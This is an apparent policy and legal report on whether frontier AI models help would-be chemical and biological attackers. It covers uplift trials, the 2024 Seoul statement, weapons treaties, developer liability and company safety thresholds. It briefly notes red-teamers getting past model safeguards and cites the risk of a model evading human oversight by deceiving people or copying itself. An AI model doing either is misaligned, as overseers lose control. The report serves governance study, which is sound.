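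Between May 2024 and February 2026, the experts became much more confident about what models know, but only slightly more confident about how much that knowledge helps an attacker. Chemistry received less attention than biology throughout. The 2026 edition also has more on specialised biological tools. It cites a study that rated 23% of the best-performing tools as having high potential for misuse, and 61.5% of those were fully open source. A separate survey of 375 tools found that only 3% had any safeguards.

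The 2026 edition warned that running a study of AI assistance in weapons development, or publishing its results, might inadvertently violate national security laws or the two weapons conventions. It listed this among the reasons researchers measure harmless stand-ins, such as making a pharmaceutical or growing low-risk bacteria. Both conventions allow work for protective purposes, so a properly authorised government study should have more freedom than a private one. But states have not agreed on which tests of this kind the conventions permit, and the resulting caution is part of why the evidence is limited.

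### Whether test scores predict what people can do

Critics of the exam results argue that a model's score may be a poor measure of what a person can do with it. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* put the question to companies after Anthropic tightened its protections for Claude Opus 4. A post for the independent evaluator METR (2026), written by a co-author of the largest laboratory trial so far, gives the same doubt as the reason for running the trial. The o3 result was impressive, the post says, but nobody knew whether a novice could use such a model to do laboratory work they otherwise could not do.

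The trial took place in the summer of 2025, and the results appeared in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* about two weeks after the 2026 scientific report. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. Over eight weeks, participants worked without guidance on five harmless tasks that together imitate the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence.

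| Result | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Completed the cell culture task | 68.8% | 55.3% |

Neither difference was statistically significant (P = 0.759 and P = 0.059). Among people who attended nearly every session, the model group did better on cell culture, 79.7% against 62.5%. They also finished that task about six days sooner. When asked what had helped most, both groups named YouTube above any single model.

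The result surprised experts and forecasters. Before the trial, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virology experts and 30 superforecasters (people with a strong record of prediction) for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. According to Hong and colleagues, respondents expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the model group to complete the core tasks.

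Several things may explain the gap between the exam and laboratory results. Experts wrote the exam questions in technical terms, whereas the novices often could not tell a good answer from a bad one. The models frequently gave wrong DNA sequences and reagents for the cloning task, and participants with access to them asked for the correct materials no more often than the internet group did. Some participants barely used the models. Heavier use did not predict success at cell culture, although AISI found that heavier users did better.

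But the trial is weaker evidence against uplift than its headline result suggests. So few people finished that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The researchers later pooled all five tasks and estimated that a model made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The model group also got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Active Site, the nonprofit that ran the trial, reasonably concludes in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that there was probably no large effect. A modest effect is quite possible. Even if the internet group's success rate had doubled, about 87 in 100 people would still have failed the core tasks.

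An earlier pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory provides weak evidence in the same direction. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) compared ten novices with and without a model and found some sign of benefit but no statistically significant difference.

Models appear to help novices much more with work done entirely on a computer. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, cites a study in which novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet across eight sets of biology tasks. Together with AISI's protocol result, this suggests that models already help a great deal with planning and analysis, and that the remaining difficulty for novices is mostly in the laboratory. The review notes that users with basic university training may gain more than novices, because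 they can ask better questions and judge the answers. Someone who has laboratory skills but lacks specific knowledge could be a greater concern than a complete beginner, and neither the Boston-area trial nor the Los Alamos pilot tested such people.

*BioTIER* (2026) also offers a practical defence of the exams. It accepts that laboratory studies are needed but argues that they are too slow, expensive and ethically constrained to replace tests of the models themselves. Participants in the 2025 trial, for example, mostly used models such as o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4, and developers had released several stronger generations by late 2026. A government that waited for a laboratory trial of each new model would get the results after newer models had been released. Hong and colleagues also warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

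Small trials are quicker but can mislead. In November 2026, Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) described an exercise in which a few novices had five hours to plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus, using either the company's Beam model or Kimi K3. The company concluded that neither model offered "material bio uplift to novice threat actors". The exercise cannot support that conclusion, because every participant had a model and there was no internet-only group for comparison. Reflection also says the results were not statistically significant, and that it is in the early stages of laboratory trials for more capable models.

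## May 2024: the Seoul ministers name the weapons and cite the treaties

On 22 May 2024, ministers from 27 countries and the European Union issued a statement in Seoul that named chemical and biological weapons and cited the treaties that ban them. The Hiroshima code had named the weapons but not the treaties, and the Bletchley Declaration had mentioned neither. The evidence was still uncertain, as the interim scientific report acknowledged that month, so the ministers described a capability that a model might have and took no position on whether any model had it.

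### The wording of paragraph 1.3

Paragraph 1.3 of the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) covers weapons. It begins by stating that assessing a frontier model "may involve defining and measuring" capabilities that could pose severe risks, "in context and without appropriate mitigations". The natural reading is that testers should judge what a model could do if its safeguards were missing or had failed. This is sensible, given how often AISI's red-teamers have got past safeguards. Biden's executive order took the same approach.

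The ministers' first example of such a capability is "meaningfully assist[ing]" someone who wants a chemical or biological weapon. They did not define "meaningfully" or name a basis for comparison, so it is unclear whether help counts if a patient person could have found the same information with a search engine. The word presumably excludes facts from a school textbook, but two governments could still disagree about whether the same 15-point uplift is meaningful. The ministers left such questions to later work on shared thresholds.

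The ministers also wrote of help in "advancing" the work, which suggests that the attacker need not complete a weapon. A model that turned a hopeless plan into a sound one would arguably meet that description, even if the group then failed in the laboratory. AISI's protocol study measured the right thing if progress on a plan is enough, but the eight-week laboratory trial is the better guide if help is meaningful only when it brings a usable weapon closer.

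The ministers called the people receiving the help "non-state actors". They did not define this term either, but in the next sentence they cited the UN Security Council's *Resolution 1540 (2004)*, which does. Its definition would cover a lone attacker, a sect or a company, but not a military laboratory working on its government's orders.

State weapons programmes are therefore missing from the paragraph. That is partly reasonable, since almost every state has already promised not to have one. But governments could also gain from AI, as Marc-Michael Blum argues in the chemical weapons chapter of *Artificial Intelligence, Non-Proliferation and Disarmament* (Reinhold, Hoffberger-Pippan and colleagues, 2025). Blum thinks large-scale chemical warfare is unlikely to return and expects small attacks or sabotage that a government could plausibly deny. States might use AI to develop incapacitating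 agents and disguise the work as research on medicines or riot control. They would probably get the technology from civilian firms by compulsion, theft or purchase, and Blum considers start-ups especially exposed. The ministers' example covers such activities only if the people carrying them out lack a state's authority.

The ministers listed four stages: development, production, acquisition and use. The Hiroshima code has nearly the same list, with "design" in place of "production". Acquisition would cover a model that helped a group deceive a supplier or steal a finished weapon, even if it taught the group no science. The ministers left out stockpiling and transfer, both of which the CWC bans, though advice from a chat model would probably help less with those.

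The ministers then added the weapons' "means of delivery". In Resolution 1540, that phrase covers only "missiles, rockets and other unmanned systems" specially designed to deliver such weapons, so an ordinary consumer drone would not qualify. The BWC uses the same phrase for anything designed to deliver biological agents for hostile purposes, with or without a pilot. The ministers did not say which meaning they intended.

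The Seoul statement omits radiological and nuclear weapons, which the G7 had included seven months earlier. No published explanation exists. The ministers may have left them out because the obvious treaty to cite for nuclear weapons, the Non-Proliferation Treaty, would have been awkward for India and Israel, which endorsed the statement but have never joined the treaty. Another possible reason is that testing had concentrated on biology and chemistry, where more of the relevant knowledge is public and the materials are easier to get than fissile material.

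The ministers also left cyberattacks out of their examples of severe risks. At Bletchley, governments had worried about "cybersecurity and biotechnology". In Seoul, the ministers replaced biotechnology with chemical and biological weapons, and their other example was a model that evades human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying itself without permission.

### The leaders' declaration and the list of signatories

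A day earlier, the leaders of ten countries and the EU had signed the Seoul Declaration. The version published by the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources does not mention weapons or any arms control treaty. The leaders referred to a "broad spectrum of opportunities and challenges" and promised to work with the UN, the G7, the G20, the OECD, the Council of Europe and the Global Partnership on AI. They also indirectly endorsed a text that covers CBRN by supporting putting the Hiroshima code into practice.

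All ten of those countries also endorsed the ministers' statement. In Seoul the larger group, which included India, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, accepted more specific wording than the smaller and more like-minded group of leaders. This counts against the explanation that the Bletchley text was vague because large groups of governments can agree only on vague language. It fits better with the idea that drafters name a weapon when they are describing a task. The ministers were explaining how to assess a model and needed an example of what to look for, whereas the leaders were setting a general direction.

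Of the 27 countries that signed, eight were from Europe (the United Kingdom, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, the Netherlands, Switzerland and Ukraine) and eight from Asia and the Pacific (South Korea, Japan, India, Indonesia, Singapore, the Philippines, Australia and New Zealand). Four were from the Americas (the United States, Canada, Mexico and Chile), four from the Middle East (Türkiye, Israel, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates) and three from Africa (Nigeria, Kenya and Rwanda). Mexico and New Zealand were not among the original signatories at Bletchley, and Brazil, China and Ireland signed there but not in Seoul.

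Chinese officials, academics and companies attended in person, and China "engaged in" that day's discussions on AI safety, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. British officials gave no reason for China's absence from the list. The treaty references were probably not the obstacle, because China belongs to both conventions and voted for Resolution 1540. China may have found it harder to accept the passages endorsing outside testing of frontier models and a larger role for AI safety institutes, but that is a guess. Brazil and Ireland are also missing from the list, and nobody has suggested that they objected to anything.

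### The sentence about treaties

After describing the risk, the ministers affirmed "the continuing importance of acting consistently with relevant international law", such as the CWC, the BWC, Resolution 1540 and international human rights law, "in accordance with each state's obligations".

This wording adds nothing to what any state already owed. Affirming that something is important does not commit a state to doing it, and "continuing" shows that the ministers had existing law in mind. The final words limit the sentence to duties that each state has under other sources of law. Israel, which is outside both conventions, could therefore endorse the sentence without accepting either convention. The EU is not a party to the conventions or a member of the UN.

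The Seoul ministers did not interpret the treaties they cited. They described AI assistance in one sentence and cited the treaties in the next, but did not write that giving such assistance, or failing to stop it, would break the treaties. Nor could they have settled the CWC's meaning for all its members, since the signatories included only 26 of the 193. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, anyone interpreting a treaty must take account of later agreements about its meaning, but those agreements must be between the treaty's members.

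A day earlier, the companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments had agreed that their thresholds should align with agreements their home governments had joined. The British press release about the ministers' statement mentioned the two conventions but not Resolution 1540, the only one of the three written specifically about private groups.

### A worked example

Suppose a company has its headquarters in a country that belongs to both conventions. It releases a general-purpose model to the public. A private group with no ties to any government uses the model to work on a chemical or biological weapon, and the model's answers materially help. The company does not know the group exists, and the country's government had no part in developing or releasing the model.

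| Provision | The company's home state | The company |
|---|---|---|
| BWC Article I: never develop, produce or acquire biological weapons | No breach, since the state did none of these things | No direct duty |
| BWC Article III: do not transfer weapons or help others get them | No breach, since the state neither transferred anything nor helped | No direct duty |
| BWC Article IV: prohibit and prevent weapons work at home | Must have adequate measures in place | Must obey the national law |
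| CWC Article I(1)(d): never assist anyone in banned activity | No breach, since the state gave no help | No direct duty |
| CWC Article VII: extend the bans to people and companies | Must make assistance a crime | Liable if its conduct and knowledge fit the crime |
| Resolution 1540, paragraph 1: give no support to such groups | No breach, since the state gave no support | No direct duty |
| Resolution 1540, paragraph 2: adopt and enforce laws against weapons work and assistance | Must have effective laws | Liable if its conduct and knowledge fit the law |
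| Resolution 1540, paragraph 3: control weapons and related materials | Must control listed technology | Must obey any controls that cover its model |

The state's "no breach" entries all rest on the general law of state responsibility. Under that law, a government is responsible for a private company's conduct if the company acts on the government's instructions or under its control, or exercises governmental powers, but not for everything companies do on its territory. If a state laboratory had released the model, or if officials had arranged the group's access, the state could be in breach of several of these provisions.

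Both conventions define the weapons partly by their purpose, a rule lawyers call the general purpose criterion. Under the definition in *CWC Treaty*, the same chemical can be lawful when a factory uses it and unlawful when a terrorist does, even if nobody had thought of that chemical until an AI model proposed it.

The criterion applies to what the group makes, however, and the company's model is not a chemical, a biological agent or a toxin. The only equipment the CWC covers is munitions, devices and items "specifically designed" for use with them. The BWC's equivalent clause covers equipment designed to use biological agents for hostile purposes. A general-purpose chat model fits neither description, though a model built specifically to guide a chemical munition might fit the CWC's. The group's product is therefore illegal from the moment the group intends it as a weapon, while the model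 that helped remains an ordinary commercial product.

The two conventions set different tests for whether the company has given unlawful assistance. Under CWC Article I(1)(d), members undertake never to "assist, encourage or induce, in any way, anyone" to do what the convention bans. "Anyone" includes private groups, and "in any way" is wide enough to include advice. BWC Article III forbids members to transfer weapons or agents to "any recipient whatsoever", but its clause on assistance is narrower and mentions only states, groups of states and international organisations. The summary in *Biological Weapons Convention*, from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), refers to assisting "anyone", which goes further than the treaty text. BWC members have narrowed the difference between the conventions by agreeing at review conferences that Article III covers recipients at every level, including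 those below the state.

Neither provision binds the company directly. However, Article VII of the CWC requires each member to prohibit people and companies on its territory from doing anything the convention forbids states to do, and the OPCW's guidance on national implementation says the same. Since states may not assist anyone in prohibited activities, national law must stop companies from doing so too. This is the clearest way the treaties apply to an AI developer. Members must also extend their criminal law to their own citizens abroad, so employees could not avoid their own country's law by working in another.

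BWC Article IV is less direct. It requires members to take "any necessary measures" to prohibit and prevent the development, production and acquisition of biological weapons on their territory or under their control, but it does not mention assistance. The company's home state plainly has a duty to stop a group working within its borders. It is less certain that the article covers the company's help to a group abroad, because the weapon is not being developed on the home state's territory.

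Resolution 1540 largely covers this case. Paragraph 2 requires states to adopt "appropriate effective laws" that prohibit any non-state actor from making or acquiring these weapons, attempting to do so, or acting as an accomplice, assisting or financing such activities. The paragraph is not limited to groups on the state's own territory. The company is also a non-state actor under the resolution's definition, so a law against assistance must be able to apply to it.

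Paragraph 3 is less helpful. It requires states to control "related materials", which include technology only if a treaty or multilateral arrangement covers it or a state has put it on its own control list. A general-purpose model is therefore outside the definition until a treaty, arrangement or national list covers it. Later paragraphs encourage states to draw up such lists and to inform industry of its obligations, but they use "calls upon" instead of "decides", the word the Council used in the binding paragraphs.

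If the company were based in Israel, the two conventions would be irrelevant to most of this analysis, which would rest almost entirely on Resolution 1540. Few states are in a similar position. Lieber Institute's *Biological Weapons* counts eight states outside the BWC, four of which have signed it. SIPRI's *Biological weapons and health security threats* counts 190 members after Comoros and Kiribati joined in 2025, one more than the Lieber Institute's figure.

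### What the company knew

The treaties require countries to outlaw assistance but do not specify what someone must know or intend for assistance to be a crime. Some contribution from the company's product can hardly be enough, because a shop that sold the group its glassware would then also be guilty. Each country has to set the standard in its own law, and the standards differ.

Pakistan's ordinance of 2000, reproduced by Derechos, closely copies the CWC. No person may "assist, encourage or induce, in any way, any other person" to carry out a banned activity. The clause does not expressly require knowledge or intent, though a court might well infer such a requirement. A Hong Kong ordinance prohibits services "intended to assist" the development or production of these weapons, according to a Hong Kong Legislative Council briefing paper. A company that wanted only to sell subscriptions would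 not have that intention. Hong Kong's controls at the time fell short of what the CWC required, according to the same paper, which proposed further legislation.

American law matters most in practice, because many of the leading developers are American. The US chemical weapons statute makes it a crime to knowingly assist or induce any person, in any way, to develop or acquire a chemical weapon. The biological weapons statute makes it a crime to knowingly assist "a foreign state or any organization". That wording does not cover helping a lone attacker, though ordinary accomplice law could fill the gap.

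The company in the example has committed no crime under these statutes, because it knew nothing about the group. But if its monitoring system had flagged the group's account, and employees had read and understood the conversations and left the account open, a prosecutor could argue that the company knew whom it was helping and with what.

The hardest case lies in between. Suppose the company's tests showed before release that the model would substantially help a novice, and the company released it without safeguards anyway. It would know that somebody might misuse the model but not who, when or whether anyone would, which is closer to recklessness than to knowing assistance. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the US Supreme Court unanimously rejected a claim that social media companies had aided an Islamic State attack by letting the group's supporters use their services, even though the companies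 allegedly knew they were doing so. That was a civil case under a terrorism statute, and the platforms had no particular connection to the attack. Answering the attackers' technical questions, as a model might, would have contributed far more directly. Still, the judgment suggests that an American court might be reluctant to treat a service open to everyone as knowing help to one criminal.

Users' intentions can also be less clear than the example assumes. Advisers to the OPCW wrote in its *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that people can use language models and automated chemistry tools "intentionally or unintentionally" in ways that undermine the CWC. They mentioned lack of awareness, too little expertise and too much trust in automated outputs. A careless chemist who follows a model's suggestion and makes something highly toxic, for a purpose the convention permits, has not necessarily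 made a chemical weapon. An accident with it could be just as deadly, but would mainly be a matter for safety law.

The government's own knowledge could also count against it. If its AI safety institute had tested the model and warned that it would help novices, officials who allowed the release could not claim ignorance. Another BWC member might then argue that the state had failed to take the "necessary measures" to prevent weapons work, or that a law limited to knowing accomplices was not "effective" under Resolution 1540. The home state would reply that both texts let each government choose its measures. The dispute would probably end there, because the BWC has no body to decide it and the Security Council's committee on Resolution 1540 has no inspectors. Governments would also have an unfortunate incentive not to test models, since they could then avoid the problem.

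### The case that existing law is enough

Blum argues that AI does not weaken the prohibition itself. Developing or producing a chemical weapon violates the CWC "whether or not it is supported by AI", and the treaty's general purpose criterion extends the ban to new chemicals. EU countries already have national laws against chemical and biological weapons. Modern Diplomacy's commentary *Rethinking Chemical Weapons Governance in the Age of AI* likewise concludes that using AI for purposes banned in CWC Article I would in principle breach that article.

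These arguments are convincing for the group in the example. A person who makes a weapon with a model's help has committed the same crime as one who used a library. The arguments also hold for a government that uses AI in its own weapons programme. They are less helpful for the company, because laws against weapons work do not establish what a developer must do to avoid contributing to it.

Human rights law, the last item in the ministers' list, offers a possible answer. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a law article, accepts that human rights obligations do not bind private developers directly, as they do states. It argues that states nevertheless have a positive duty to protect life, which requires a precautionary approach to dangerous AI whether a public body or a private company controls the system. If that is right, the home state may have to regulate the company before anyone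 is hurt. But the argument depends on how much evidence of a threat triggers the duty, and experts dispute the evidence on chemical and biological misuse.

### The case that there is a gap

Critics have identified several gaps, some more persuasive than others. NTI's *Redefining Biological Weapons* (2025), written for a biosecurity competition, contends that AI and synthetic biology are outpacing the BWC's definition of a biological weapon and creating an "accountability vacuum". It proposes expanding the convention to cover harm to infrastructure and combined cyber and biological threats. Some of those threats may lie outside the treaty, but for the example here, the definition is one of the stronger parts of the law. It covers biological agents and toxins by their purpose, whatever their origin, so it applies to those created with AI as it does to any others.

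*Biotechnologies and the Treaty Gap*, from INSS, a research institute at the US National Defense University, makes a better case. The BWC is a treaty between states, but biotechnology is becoming easier for private individuals to use. Resolution 1540 "partially bridges this gap", but it depends on each country setting up its own laws and regulators, and countries have done so unevenly. A developer could therefore face strict rules in one country and hardly any in another, although both governments owe the same duty to the Security Council. The commentary also argues that the BWC's language has not kept up with "intangible transfers", meaning transfers of knowledge, data or software that never pass through customs.

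Nicolini goes further in *Reassessing Non-Proliferation in the Age of Autonomous Systems*, arguing that Resolution 1540 does not account for intangible AI technologies with both civilian and military uses. This is too strong for the resolution as a whole, because the Council's definition of related materials includes technology and the required ban on assistance is not limited to physical goods. The criticism is fair for the control lists, since paragraph 3 does not clearly require a state to control a model that nobody has listed.

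Listing AI models would be difficult too. An article in *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), published by UNICRI, the UN's crime and justice research institute, describes the difficulty of defining which AI items to control and checking how buyers actually use them. An official who licenses the export of a chemical can ask how much the buyer needs and whether that quantity fits the stated purpose. A chat model has no comparable quantity to check, and the same customer can use it for both homework and a weapon. The article therefore predicts that checks on the end user will become more important. Such checks would be hard to apply to a public service with millions of users, and impossible to apply to an open-weight model after people have downloaded it.

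The two sides disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Blum is confident about the ban on chemical weapons, but he also reports the view of Thomas Wuchte, a former US coordinator for Resolution 1540, that the resolution's committee should consider extending trade controls to new technologies. Wuchte says the committee has been reluctant to discuss this. Blum expects the political climate to block any substantial revision. According to Reinhold and colleagues' compendium, he also wants the EU to wait before adding rules on AI and chemical weapons, arguing that the risks were still unclear and that premature rules might be weak or soon need repealing.

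Most countries can already prosecute an attacker and anyone who knowingly helps. The law is weaker against a developer who carelessly releases a capable model without adequate tests or safeguards, not knowing who will use it. No provision of the two conventions or Resolution 1540 expressly requires a company to test a model, set a threshold or withhold a dangerous model. A government could impose those duties through its own legislation without first amending a treaty.

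## May 2024 to February 2025: the company commitments and the thresholds they produced

In Seoul, 16 companies voluntarily promised to test their models, set thresholds and withhold any model they could not make safe enough. The weapons treaties do not require these steps of them. The British and South Korean governments announced these promises, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, on 21 May 2024, the day before the ministers' statement. The companies had until the Paris summit in February 2025 to publish safety frameworks "focused on severe risks". The commitments do not mention chemical or biological weapons.

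### The eight paragraphs

In the text archived by AGORA, the first five paragraphs cover managing risk, the sixth covers accountability inside the company, and the last two cover transparency to outsiders.

| Paragraph | Promise | Qualification |
|---|---|---|
| I | Assess risks before release, and before and during training | The training part applies "as appropriate" |
| II | Set thresholds for intolerable risk and monitor how close each model is | Home governments contribute "as appropriate" |
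| III | Explain how the company will keep risks within the thresholds, including by securing unreleased models against theft | None |
| IV | Set out what happens when a model reaches a threshold, and withhold it if nothing brings the risk down | Withholding is for "the extreme" |
| V | Keep improving the company's ability to do all this | None |
| VI | Assign responsibilities and resources | None |
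| VII | Publish how the company is carrying out the promises, and share more with trusted bodies such as home governments | Companies may hold back details that would increase risk or expose sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the public benefit |
| VIII | Explain how outsiders help assess the risks and the company's compliance | "if at all" |

A company that involves no outsiders can satisfy paragraph VIII by saying so. Paragraph IV is the strictest, but the company sets its own risk threshold and judges whether the remaining risk is below it.

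The companies never defined "severe risks". The ministers gave examples the next day, but in a separate text that no company signed. A company could therefore publish a framework entirely about other dangers, as the Canadian developer Cohere did. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists the risks Cohere covered as malware, child sexual exploitation, illegal discrimination and insecure code. The other 11 frameworks in METR's survey all mention biological weapons, and nine of those also cover chemical weapons, counting a reference to "biochemical weaponization" by the South Korean firm Naver. Most companies covered these weapons despite their omission from the Seoul text, probably because Anthropic and OpenAI had already put them at the centre of the frameworks they published in 2023.

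Paragraphs I and VII could have given governments early warning of a dangerous model. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, suggests that before training begins, a company could disclose, among other things, the capabilities it expects, whether the model will approach a threshold, and how much biological sequence data it will learn from. A government institute could use this information to prepare its tests in advance. Belfield argues that disclosure would place little burden on companies because they already hold the information, though he accepts that they regard their training data as a commercial secret and that some details should go only to governments.

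### Aligning thresholds with treaties

Under paragraph II, companies' thresholds "should align with relevant international agreements to which their home governments are party". A company's home government is the government of the country where it is headquartered. All the signatories' home countries belong to both the CWC and the BWC, so the clause covers both conventions if it covers any weapons treaty. Resolution 1540 fits the wording less well, because states are party to the UN Charter but not to a Security Council resolution.

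It is unclear what "align" requires. A threshold marks where a risk becomes intolerable, which implies that some lower level of risk is acceptable, but the conventions prohibit all weapons work. Read literally, the clause would make any help intolerable, and even a model that can only explain school chemistry would exceed the threshold.

At a minimum, a company based in a state that has joined the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Biological Weapons Convention should have a threshold for each kind of weapon. Cohere has no threshold for either. G42, from the United Arab Emirates, and the American start-up Magic have thresholds for biological weapons only.

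On a more demanding reading, the size of the attack and the identity of the attacker also matter. The conventions ban weapons whether they could kill five people or thousands, and they ban government programmes as well as terrorist ones. Many company thresholds start at severe or catastrophic harm and concern individuals or small groups. A model could therefore stay below such a threshold while helping with a small poisoning or a state's secret programme, both of which the conventions prohibit.

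A company's lawyers would probably read the clause more narrowly, to mean only that no threshold may permit conduct that national weapons law makes a crime. The company already had to obey that law. The clause also uses "should" rather than the "will" used in the promises themselves.

The companies do not appear to have used the treaties when writing their thresholds. METR reproduces the chemical and biological thresholds of nine companies, and none of those thresholds cites either treaty. The full frameworks may cite one elsewhere, but a company would have most reason to do so in the threshold itself. OpenAI does use an official category to illustrate its highest level of biological risk, but the category comes from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public health agency.

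### Who signed and who published

The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) names the original 16 companies. Nine were American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others were Cohere; Mistral AI (France); Naver and Samsung Electronics (South Korea); G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute (United Arab Emirates); and Zhipu AI (China). Four more joined on 7 February 2025, three days before the deadline: Nvidia and Magic from the United States, and MiniMax and 01.AI from China (MLex, 2025).

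Most companies published their frameworks late. Only four companies had one by September 2024, according to *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024), and three of those were Seoul signatories. Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs in the days before the Paris summit opened on 10 February 2025. xAI had only a draft, much of it placeholders, and published a fuller version in August 2025, according to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. The table relies on METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, for the companies that never published a framework.

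| Record | Signatories |
|---|---|
| Framework by the deadline | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI |
| Draft by the deadline, fuller version in August 2025 | xAI |
| Joined in February 2025, framework published by December 2025 | Nvidia |
| Something narrower | IBM (a summary of its existing practices), Samsung (a framework for AI that runs on its devices) |
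| No framework | 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI |

In total, 12 of the 20 signatories had published frameworks. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2025) reach the same total in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*. The eight signatories that had yet to publish included all three Chinese ones. The Future of Life Institute covered fewer companies in its *AI Safety Index* (2026), which uses evidence up to 3 June 2026. It found that Zhipu still had no published framework and urged Mistral to publish a full one.

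On 19 February 2025, the watchdog The Midas Project (2025) announced the results of its Seoul Commitment Tracker, which graded the 16 original signatories on how well they had met their commitments. Ten had not publicly fulfilled every component, including Meta, even though it had published its framework on time. Six companies received an F, and the highest grade was Anthropic's B-. The group found every company's risk thresholds vague and incomplete.

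METR finds capability thresholds in nine of the 12 frameworks, all except those of Naver, Cohere and Nvidia. By this count, fewer than half of the 20 signatories produced thresholds, the main thing paragraph II asks for. METR also finds conditions for halting deployment in nine frameworks and conditions for halting development in eight, though the companies had promised both.

Some of the missing companies may have thought the promise did not apply to them, since the commitments cover only frontier models and a firm could argue that it had none. That would be a reasonable position for Samsung, whose framework concerns AI on phones and appliances. But the firms had all signed voluntarily as developers of frontier AI.

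### The thresholds compared

The next table gives the lowest threshold at which each of five companies must add protections against chemical or biological misuse. The wording is from METR's December 2025 survey. Meta's and G42's texts date from the original deadline, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had since revised theirs. METR's *Published company policies* shows that Anthropic has issued seven versions since the one in force in February 2025.

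| Company and level | Whose ability the model raises | How much | Compared with | Chemical and biological risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, CBRN-3 | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | "Significantly help" them make or obtain a weapon and deploy it | Not stated | One threshold for all CBRN weapons |
| OpenAI, High | "Novice" actors with a basic relevant technical background | "Meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create a known threat | Tools available in 2021 | One threshold for the two together |
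| Google DeepMind, CBRN uplift level 1 | "Low to medium resourced actors" | Enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" | A world without generative AI | One threshold for all CBRN weapons |
| Meta, Outcome 1 | Small groups with low or moderate skill | Enough to "uniquely enable" the spread of known medium-impact weapons | Other ways of doing the same thing, by implication | Together here, but Meta's two higher outcomes are biological only |
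| G42 | Someone with only introductory biology experience | "Enabling" that person to develop a biological weapon | Not stated | Biological only |

All five focus on roughly the same person, someone with limited training who wants to make a known type of weapon. None has a separate threshold for chemical weapons, though OpenAI's wording, "biological or chemical", at least makes clear that a model strong in chemistry and weak in biology would count.

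A model's measured uplift depends on what it is compared with. In the invented exercise from the opening section, 20 of 100 volunteers passed with web search and 35 passed with a model. Suppose a rival's free model had already raised the pass rate to 33%. Against OpenAI's fixed baseline, the tools of 2021, the new model's uplift is still 15 points. Amazon counts only help beyond "other publicly available research or tools", which arguably include the rival's model, so by its measure the uplift is 2 points. If every company used Amazon's measure, each new model could look harmless compared with the previous one while the help available to an attacker kept growing. OpenAI's baseline avoids this, but it could oblige the company to restrict a model when an equally helpful one is already free to download.

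None of the five companies gives a number for how much help is too much. Their thresholds use words like "significantly" and "meaningful", so whoever interprets the test results has to judge whether a model has crossed them. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) quotes Anthropic's April 2026 statement about its own lower threshold that "it is hard to be confident regarding whether a model passes".

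Meta comes closest to describing something a tester could observe. One of its scenarios is that small groups with little skill "can consistently execute relevant and complex wet-lab biological protocols". The models in the eight-week laboratory trial of 2025 would have fallen well short of that, because very few of the novices who used them finished the core tasks. But the results of AISI's protocol study might count towards Anthropic's threshold, "significantly help", because novices were much more likely to write a workable plan with a model. The same evidence could therefore put a model above one company's threshold and below another's.

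xAI does have a number, but it measures something else. The company and the biosecurity group SecureBio wrote a set of harmless and restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and xAI will release a system only if it answers fewer than 1 in 20 of the restricted ones. This is a test of refusals. The Seoul text allows it, since companies may define thresholds by their safeguards, and outsiders could check it more easily than they could check "meaningful". But it doesn't show how useful the answers would be to a person who got past the refusals.

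The companies agree less about help to experts. OpenAI's higher threshold, Critical, covers a model that enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new kind of threat, or that could carry out the whole process without human intervention. Anthropic's CBRN-4 covered substantial help to "moderately resourced state programs", making it one of the few thresholds concerned with governments. By April 2026 Anthropic had changed the example to expert-backed teams. Google has no second CBRN level. Microsoft's scale starts lower, and its "medium" level already includes some help to a PhD-level expert with a known threat.

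Anterola and colleagues tried to turn this language into a common minimum that an auditor could check. They start from expected harm:

expected harm = number of attempts × chance that an attempt succeeds × harm if it succeeds

The risk that a model adds is the risk with the model minus the risk without it. Suppose, for illustration, that ten groups a year attempt an attack and each has a 1% chance of success, which gives 0.1 expected successes a year. If a model doubled both the number of groups and their chance of success, expected successes would rise to 0.4 a year. A threshold based only on how much the model helps each attacker would reflect the doubled chance of success but not the doubled number of attempts. Google's wording fits this approach best because it refers to expected harm, but Google gives no figure for "severe scale".

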